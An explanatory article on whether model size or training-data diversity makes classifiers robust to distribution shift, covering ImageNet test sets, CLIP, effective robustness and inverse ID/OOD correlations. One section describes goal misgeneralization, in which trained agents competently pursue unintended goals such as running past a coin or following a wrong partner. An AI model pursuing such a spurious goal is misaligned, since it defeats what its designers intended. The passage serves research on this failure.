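# Model size and data diversity as sources of robustness to distribution shift

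## What does it mean to set model size against data diversity?

People often use machine-learning models on data that differ from the training examples, a difference called distribution shift. Accuracy usually drops under such a shift, often because the model learned a shortcut. A classifier may have learned a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in its training images, and an agent (a model that takes actions) may have learned a goal that merely earned the same reward as the intended one. Setting model size against data diversity means asking whether a larger model would correct such a fault, or whether the correction depends on training data that cover a wider range of conditions.

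Much of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers can easily compare hundreds of models on the same shifted images. There is less evidence about agents and their goals, so arguments about goals often rely on the image results.

### Distribution shift and the ImageNet test sets

A distribution here is the process that produces inputs and their correct answers. It includes which objects occur and how often, who photographed them, and who chose the labels. Nobody can write this process down for real photographs, so researchers work with samples. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of new samples from the training distribution that a model answers correctly, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same measure on samples from a shifted distribution.

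The usual in-distribution test is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each with one of 1,000 categories. Five other test sets use different pictures with some or all of the same categories.

Among the shifted test sets, ImageNet-V2 stays closest to the original ImageNet test set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the original source, using photographs from about the same years and giving crowdworkers the original instructions. Classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, too much to attribute to chance, since sampling error is only about one point. When the team kept only the easiest images in their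 pool, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, which suggests that a small detail of image selection had produced the shift. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite a reanalysis that found a drop of 3.6 percent after correcting for selection biases.

Two of the sets replace photographs with pictures in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. When a class had too few images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues built, has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including cartoons, origami, embroidery,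 tattoos and toys. It also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on the two sets are not independent.

ObjectNet contains only photographs, but it removes the usual patterns in how they are composed. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the shared classes, classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 percent worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

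Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected the images in ImageNet-A by difficulty, as described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures of 200 classes and removed every one that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and people picked 80 of those for the final set of 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores about 2 percent on this set. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent.

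All five are natural shifts as *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines the term, because the test images are unmodified, with the small exception of the flipped sketches. In a synthetic shift, someone alters existing images to test robustness. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet's validation images with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage added at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 such corruptions.

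Synthetic shifts are easy to create and exactly repeatable, but researchers disagree about how well they predict robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models through 213 test conditions and found that robustness to altered images carried over little, if at all, to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues found cases where it did carry over. Training on artificially distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings, from 63.9 to 53.2 percent. Yet similar distortions hardly helped a classifier of North American storefronts when it was tested on storefronts in France, where error rates roughly doubled. Distorting textures seems to help with drawings, whose textures are unusual, but there is little reason to expect it to help with foreign architecture.

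A test set is "out of distribution" only relative to a particular training set. Pencil sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet, but a model trained on a large scrape of the web may have seen thousands of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues point out in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) that nobody had guaranteed that the ImageNet variants were unlike web data. Domain contamination occurs when the training data already contain the kind of image that is supposed to be unseen in the test.

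### Three things that "scale" runs together

People who say that scale makes models robust may mean larger models, more data, or more diverse data. Model size is the number of trainable parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Data quantity is the number of training examples drawn from a fixed distribution. Data diversity is the range of conditions and feature combinations that the training distribution covers.

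An experimenter can vary model size, data quantity and data diversity separately. Training a wider or deeper network on the same images changes model size. Discarding a random half of the images changes only quantity, because the remaining half still comes from the same distribution. Replacing some of the images with an equal number from another source can change diversity without changing quantity. The amount of compute used in training is a poor proxy for any of the three, since it rises with both network size and the number of training examples.

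In practice, model size and the amount of training data tend to grow together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, a method for learning from images and their captions. CLIP reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.5 percent for an earlier system of the same general type. But CLIP also had ten times the data, a vision model that needed nearly 100 times the computation per prediction, and a newer kind of network. The researchers warned readers not to treat the comparison as a test of the method. Because so many things changed at once, it can't isolate the effect of model size either.

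ImageNet illustrates the difference between data quantity and diversity. Its annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Another million images collected under the same instructions would add more dogs and teapots, in somewhat more poses, but still almost no cartoons of either. A model trained on them would learn more about how these objects look in photographs and almost nothing about how they look in cartoons.

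Hendrycks and colleagues ran something close to this experiment, using a ResNet-50 first trained on the fuller ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many labelled images. The table gives error rates on ordinary photographs and on renditions of the same 200 classes.

| Model | Error on photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, ten times the labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
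| ResNet-152 (a deeper network) | 6.8 | 58.7 |

Training on ten times the data improved performance on the renditions by about one point. The larger dataset spans some 21,000 categories instead of 1,000, which widened the range of objects but left the range of styles about the same. A dataset can therefore be diverse in one respect but not another, and robustness to a given shift depends on whether the training data vary in the respect in which the test data differ.

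The last row is a reason not to dismiss size. The deeper network had nearly the same error on photographs as the network that had the extra data, but it did about four points better on renditions. This is only one pair of networks and one kind of shift, and most of the errors remained. The effect of size still needs to be measured, and a fair measurement has to allow for the fact that better models do better nearly everywhere. A measure called effective robustness is meant to do this.

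Adding training data also has mixed results. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, yet some models trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet gained no robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest further dividing data into scale, diversity, density and closeness to the test set. A large web dataset can differ from ImageNet in all four.

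### How CLIP works

CLIP models held up under natural shifts far better than earlier classifiers, but they also differed from those classifiers in many ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) sets aside model size and architecture and still lists five possible causes of this robustness, with the size of the training set and its distribution listed separately.

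The training data were 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. No one sorted the images into categories. To cover many subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

Training uses two networks: an image encoder that turns each picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder that turns each caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) between every image and every caption. The results form an N × N grid. The N entries on the diagonal are for true pairs, in which an image is matched with its own caption, and the other N² − N are for false pairs. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion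 false pairs.

Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, divided by a scaling factor that the model also learns. The probability that the model assigns to caption j for image i is

p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)),

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The loss for image i is −log p(i | i), which is small when the true caption gets most of the probability. The program computes the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to the images, and averages the two. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce the result, pulling true pairs together and pushing false pairs apart.

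A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector too, and the model predicts the class whose sentence vector is closest to it. The sentence helps because captions are seldom single words. A class name alone can also be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the crane that is a machine and the crane that is a bird. The best CLIP model reached its 76.2 percent this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs. A developer who wants to use those photographs can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data for a particular task.

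A "zero-shot" model has had no training on the task's own dataset, but it may have been trained on similar images. The CLIP family still allows one clean comparison of model sizes, because Radford and colleagues trained all eight models on the same collection of image-text pairs. The largest of the CLIP ResNets uses about 64 times the computation of the smallest.

### Wrong cues and wrong goals

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Wang and colleagues give the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can tell the two apart by detecting water, but it will then misclassify a tortoise in water. While collecting ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues saw classifiers associate snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Such cues lower the error within the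 training distribution, and another million photographs with the same correlations would only reinforce them.

Zero-shot models are partly protected from spurious correlations, because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot have learned quirks peculiar to ImageNet. But Radford and colleagues caution that it can still exploit a spurious correlation found in both its own training data and the test. For example, many web photos show turtles in the sea, so a model trained on them could use the water to identify turtles.

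The counterpart for agents is a spurious goal, an unintended goal that earns the same reward as the intended one across the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the far end learned to run to the end and often skipped the coin when it was elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same behavior after training on 100,000 generated levels. None of those levels was a distinguishing level, one where the two goals call for different actions.

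Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that differs from the one intended in training. Its competence distinguishes this from ordinary failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, because otherwise the failure could be due to its lack of ability.

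Their general account covers both classifiers and agents. Training searches for parameter values that score well on the training data. Two sets of values may score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere, and which one training finds depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. On this account, "look for water" and "run to the end" are the same kind of mistake. Model size could matter because a larger network may have different inductive biases.

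The likeness may be only partial. Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance, but add that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model copies given labels. Recognizing a tortoise and answering "tortoise" are nearly the same thing for a classifier, whereas an agent could in principle recognize a coin perfectly well and still have no tendency to go to it. Making an agent larger might therefore improve its perception without changing its goal, or even make it better at pursuing the wrong one. The stakes also differ, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer itself into states that a clumsy one would rarely reach.

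Results about cues in classifiers therefore suggest a hypothesis about goals in agents. Testing it requires training agents of different sizes on the same levels, and training agents of one size on sets with and without distinguishing levels.

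## How is robustness measured when models differ in accuracy?

Better classifiers do better on nearly every test set, so a large network that beats a small one on sketches need not have learned anything particular about sketches. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. The first gets 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent on the shifted one, and the second gets 90 and 76. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points while the first model's drops only 5, so it seems odd to call the second more robust. To judge whether size adds robustness, we need to know how much OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given ID accuracy.

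### Lower scores in the same order

Researchers found a way to compare the robustness of models that differ in accuracy while investigating a different problem. By 2019, they had been tuning image classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, and the high scores might have partly reflected that tuning. To find out, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 and remade the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students took the role of the original student labelers.

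The drop on the new images was too large to be chance, so it had to come from tuning to the old test set or from a real difference between the old and new distributions. Comparing a long series of models, rather than testing just one, can separate these causes. The newest models came out of the most tuning, so they should have lost the most accuracy if tuning had inflated the scores.

More accurate models generally lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much weaker model based on a method older than convolutional networks fell from 85.6 to 73.1. On ImageNet, the top model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. The ImageNet ranking hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the top model dropped to third.

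Straight lines fit both sets of results well. In percentages, they are

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet.

Both slopes are above 1, so each point of accuracy gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had caused the same fixed drop in accuracy for every model, but they saw no sign of diminishing returns.

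Any change that raised accuracy on the old images also raised it on the new ones and narrowed the gap between the two accuracies. A deeper, more accurate network would therefore look more robust than a shallow one even if depth did not specifically help with the shift.

### How far the pattern extends

A remade test set is a mild shift, and most of the models in these comparisons were convolutional networks, so the pattern might have been peculiar to that setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for it much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on samples from one distribution, varying the type of model, the training algorithm, the random seed and the number of examples. They tested every model on both distributions and plotted it as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.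 They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on partly trained versions. The models ranged from modern networks to simple methods such as nearest neighbors, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images.

They also rescaled both axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so equal steps in accuracy don't mean equal progress. Going from 50 to 55 percent removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 94 to 99 percent removes five-sixths of them. The probit transformation accounts for this by stretching the scale near its ends. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2. The logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), has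 nearly the same effect. Rescaling makes the linear trend tighter, but the trend is present without it. For ImageNet-V2, the R², which is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, rises from 0.98 on the ordinary scale to almost exactly 1 on either the probit or the logit scale.

The table gives some of the fits that Miller and colleagues obtained on the probit scale.

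| Training distribution | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second remake | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |

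The satellite result is probably the most reassuring, because that shift comes from a practical task. The models sort images into 62 kinds of land and building use, and the land and buildings change between the training years and the test years. The fit was about as close when Miller and colleagues scored each model only on the region where it did worst, usually Africa.

The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras. When the shifted test used cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch. Some of that scatter is measurement error, since many of the species have ten or fewer test pictures. A few other shifts, such as tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, showed no precise linear trend.

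Where the line does hold, models fall much closer to it than older theory would suggest. Classical guarantees only limit the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracies to some measure of the distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, they allow two models with equal ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracies. In these experiments, OOD accuracy was often far below ID accuracy but almost fully predictable from it. For shifts like the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remakes, Miller and colleagues conjecture that any model trained in the usual way on the original data will land within one percentage point of the line.

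### Size moves a model along the line

In the experiments most relevant to model size, Miller and colleagues compared new models with lines they had already fitted. On CIFAR-10, they varied the depth of a residual network from 18 to 101 layers, along with its learning rate and other settings, and tested the networks after each of 350 passes through the training data. They also varied the number of random image features in a simpler model from 1 to 16,384, and trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. Each of these changes altered accuracy, but the new points still fell on the original line, with an R² of 0.99. The new points also stayed on the line for the satellite images.

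So a deeper network ends up further along the line, with higher accuracy on both tests, but does not rise above it. Longer training and more examples from the same distribution have the same effect. In these experiments, a small network trained on plenty of data and a large one trained on little data will have about the same OOD accuracy if they have the same ID accuracy.

This experiment covers a narrow range of depths by current standards, but other work on model size agrees with it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compares differently sized members of DeiT3, a family of image classifiers, under image changes of gradually increasing strength. The larger models had higher OOD accuracy and smaller drops in accuracy. With ID accuracy held fixed, however, the partial correlation between parameter count and OOD accuracy was −0.358. Taken literally, this means a larger model did slightly worse than a smaller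 one of equal ID accuracy. Because one family has only a handful of sizes, the negative sign matters less than the lack of any benefit from size beyond higher ID accuracy.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) by loss instead of accuracy. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For models trained on the same data, loss on the correct answers to test questions followed a smooth curve when plotted against loss on general web text. Making the models deeper or wider moved them along this curve, but changing the training data gave a different curve.

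Two of their models had the same architecture, and each had 417 million parameters and an average loss of 3.58 on general text. On five sets of test questions, however, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of web pages, had an average loss of 4.04, while the one trained on C4, another web collection, had 4.78. Most of that gap came from one set, the exam-style questions of MMLU, so the benefit of FineWeb-Edu was very uneven across the sets.

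The comparison with image classifiers is loose, because the test questions are a different task, not a shifted sample of the training text. The models were also small. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think much larger models are unlikely to deviate from the curve, but they don't rule it out.

### Effective robustness

If size, training time and same-distribution data all keep a model on the line, then the line is the natural standard of comparison. Taori and colleagues had already defined a measure on this basis. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a model whose ID accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is

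ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

which is the number of percentage points by which the model's OOD accuracy exceeds the line. They fitted β to 78 standard models, meaning models trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no special technique for robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as

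logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b,

where w and b come from an ordinary linear regression on the rescaled accuracies.

In an invented example with w = 1 and b = −0.6, baseline models follow logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.6. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so this shift multiplies each baseline model's odds of a correct answer by about 0.55. A baseline model with 75 percent ID accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to about 1.65 to 1 under the shift, or 62.2 percent accuracy. A model with the same ID accuracy that scores 70 percent on the shifted test has 7.8 points of effective robustness.

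| Invented model | ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Actual OOD accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 75.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 0 |
| Robust model | 75.0 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 7.8 |
| Larger model | 85.0 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0 |
| Larger model, guessing on half the images | 42.6 | 28.9 | 37.9 | 9.0 |

The larger model has no effective robustness, meaning that its improvement on the shifted images is no more than we would expect from its higher ID accuracy. It is still the most accurate of the four models on those images, so it is the best choice for someone who needs to classify them. It makes about a third fewer errors there than the baseline model and beats the robust model by almost six points.

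On ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong, Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight additional points on ImageNet-A. They therefore had to fit the baseline in two pieces, with a bend at ResNet-50. A model that improves along the steep part gains a lot of OOD accuracy but no effective robustness, because the baseline already predicts that gain.

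ResNet-152's error rate on ImageNet-R's renditions, which include cartoons and embroidery, was about five percentage points lower than that of the shallower ResNet-50. But ResNet-152 was also slightly more accurate on photographs, so its advantage on renditions may not reflect greater robustness. A baseline with a slope of about 1.4 on the logit scale would account for the whole advantage. Two networks are too few to establish the slope, so the measure needs a large collection of baseline models.

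The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Suppose the larger model must choose among 1,000 classes and guesses at random on half of the images. Its accuracy drops sharply on both tests, yet it now has 9 points of effective robustness, more than the robust model, because guessing moves a model along a straight path on the ordinary accuracy scale, where the baseline is curved. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone can produce models above the baseline in this way.

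Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying some technique to f, its relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

A useful technique should make both effective and relative robustness positive. The guessing model fails this test, with a relative robustness of almost −38 points. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small alterations designed to fool it, can also fail. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on video, scoring each model on the worst frame among several nearly identical ones. On one of the video sets, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, because ordinary models were more accurate even on the worst frames.

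Taori and colleagues used this measure to study the effect of adding data. They trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and separately cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. Each change affected accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

Models that used large amounts of data from other sources were the main exceptions, though their effective robustness varied. One network that used 300 million images collected by Google had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, meaning its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network that used the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. On ImageNet-R, the highest effective robustness for a model with extra data was 29.1 points.

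Measuring effective robustness requires baseline models that cover a reasonable range of ID accuracies, and sometimes they don't. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) compared 15 models on blood-cell images. All the ID scores lay between 0.98 and 0.997, while scores on one shifted dataset ran from 0.39 to 0.70. A line fitted to points with such similar ID scores predicts almost nothing. The choice of ID test also matters when models were trained on different data, which is a serious complication for CLIP.

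### Why there would be a line at all

Recht and colleagues offered a simple picture of how a line could arise. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill, and that a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty t correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the model's accuracy on that set works out to

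Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).

The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of accuracy is a linear function of s. Since probit accuracies on two test sets are both linear in the same skill, each is a linear function of the other. The weakness of this model is that nobody knows what "difficulty" refers to in actual photographs, and Recht and colleagues warned readers not to take it as the true explanation.

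Miller and colleagues instead derived a line from explicit assumptions about the data. Their model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, centered at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ computes the weighted sum θ·x and predicts the class from its sign.

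The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive gives the ID accuracy:

acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

Now let the distribution shift. The class mean becomes αμ + βΔ and the spread becomes γσ. Here α shrinks or stretches the original difference between the classes, γ changes the noise, and Δ is a displacement of length 1 in a random direction, with β setting its size (this β is a number, unrelated to the baseline function above). Putting the new mean and spread into the same formula and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

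Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 84.1 percent ID accuracy has 75.8 percent OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7 percent ID accuracy has 91.9 percent OOD accuracy.

The last term depends on θ·Δ / ‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the displacement. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the last term is no larger than

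(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

In their 100,000-dimensional simulation, its typical size was about 0.05 on the probit scale, or at most two percentage points of accuracy.

The derivation gives a reason size might not help. In the simulation, Miller and colleagues varied the number of training examples and let the classifiers use from 50 to 3,000 of the input's coordinates, a rough stand-in for model size. These choices change how well θ picks up the original difference between the classes, and therefore ID accuracy. They can't make θ point toward Δ, because samples from the training distribution contain no information about Δ. Data from another distribution can provide that information. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one, OOD accuracy rose above the line, while ID accuracy fell.

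The model is far simpler than any set of photographs. The proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbors and random forests followed the same line in the simulation. The theorem's line also passes through 50 percent on both axes, while the fitted lines for real data can have an offset. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the model to predict which real shifts will produce a line.

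The most important assumption is that the displacement is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. That may be reasonable for a remade test set, where many small details of image selection change at once. It is much less reasonable when the shift reverses a cue that the classifiers rely on, such as the water behind a sea turtle. The last term can then be large, and it can vary between classifiers depending on how heavily each relies on the cue.

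## When does higher accuracy fail to carry over to a new setting?

ID and OOD accuracy fall on a straight line only under certain shifts. The Gaussian model of this line assumes no shift in any spurious feature that classifiers rely on. When such a feature does shift, the line can disappear or even slope downwards, in which case the models with the highest ID accuracy have the lowest OOD accuracy.

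### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, using two features. The core feature averages 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The spurious feature averages 2 and −2, so it predicts the class better during training. Both features have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution shift then flips the sign of the spurious feature and leaves the core feature unchanged.

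For a linear classifier with weights (a, b) on the core and spurious features, the accuracies are

ID accuracy = Φ((a + 2b) / √(a² + b²)),

OOD accuracy = Φ((a − 2b) / √(a² + b²)).

With weights (1, 0.5), ID accuracy is Φ(2 / 1.118), or 96.3 percent. After the flip, the two features' contributions cancel on average, and accuracy falls to chance, 50 percent.

The table also includes two milder shifts. One doubles the noise in both features, and the other shrinks the average of the spurious feature from 2 to 1 without flipping it.

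| Weights (core, spurious) | ID accuracy (%) | Noise doubled (%) | Spurious feature halved (%) | Spurious feature flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 96.3 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 50.0 |
| (1, 1) | 98.3 | 85.6 | 92.1 | 24.0 |
| (1, 2) | 98.7 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 9.0 |

When the noise doubles, the accuracies of the four classifiers lie exactly on a rising line on the probit scale, and the classifier that relies most on the spurious feature scores best. When the spurious feature flips, the classifiers' ranking reverses. Halving the feature puts the accuracies on a curve that rises and then bends down.

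The weights (1, 2) give the highest ID accuracy that any classifier can reach on this task. Training an ordinary linear classifier on more examples from the same distribution would therefore bring its accuracy after the flip closer to 9 percent.

These four classifiers differ only in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Real models also differ in how well they detect the core feature, and detecting it better raises both accuracies. The slope across a set of real models depends on which difference is larger.

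The core feature is also the weaker one here, so a classifier can do better in training by using the other. But classifiers can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature isn't weaker. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of repeated small corrections, and explained why they come to rely on spurious features even in tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed.

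### Tissue slides and noisy images

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumor. The OOD test uses slides from a hospital that is not in the training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95 percent ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent. Because there is no linear trend to use as a baseline, effective robustness has no clear meaning on this shift.

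The spread remained when the team averaged each model over ten training runs, so it isn't just due to chance in individual runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread either. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images, reduced it a good deal but did not eliminate it.

Some of the spread may come from the test set. Many patches come from the same slide and look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images. A repetitive test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than a repetitive training set did.

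The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can also weaken without any spurious feature. Adding artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images gave an almost perfect linear fit, but adding random noise gave an R² of 0.44. The noise is equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. A classifier that depends on directions where images hardly vary can have high ID accuracy and still lose much of that accuracy when the noise is added. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicted. They could not explain why every type of corruption gave a closer linear fit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

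### Inverse correlations in real datasets

When models' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies are widely scattered, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. A downward slope is worse, because the model with the best ID accuracy then performs poorly OOD. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward slopes within the Camelyon17 scatter.

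In one experiment, researchers pretrained ten copies of a network, each from a different random seed. They then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, using ten more seeds. For nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

These classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty whenever two members of a group responded to the same changes in their input. This pushed them to use different features. The new classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell, much like the column for the halved feature in the worked example.

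Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the points formed a nearly vertical line and the downward slopes disappeared. A study that trains every model for the same time, or keeps only the version with the best ID accuracy, leaves out the models needed to see a trade-off.

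The Camelyon17 result has limits. The team retrained only the last layer, and the most visible part of the slope comes from a method designed to produce unusual classifiers. But they also tested five other datasets with ordinary training methods and found some inverse correlation in four of them:

- **Research abstracts.** Models sorted abstracts into 172 subject categories and then faced abstracts from a different period. There was a clear trade-off, both between training methods and between stages of a single training run.
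- **Waterbirds.** This synthetic dataset pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, and the test reverses the pairing. Higher ID accuracy went with lower worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.
- **Online comments.** Models had to detect toxic comments when the mention of certain social groups was spuriously linked to toxicity. Fully fine-tuned models reached their best ID and worst-group accuracies at different times, but there was little trade-off when only the last layer was trained.
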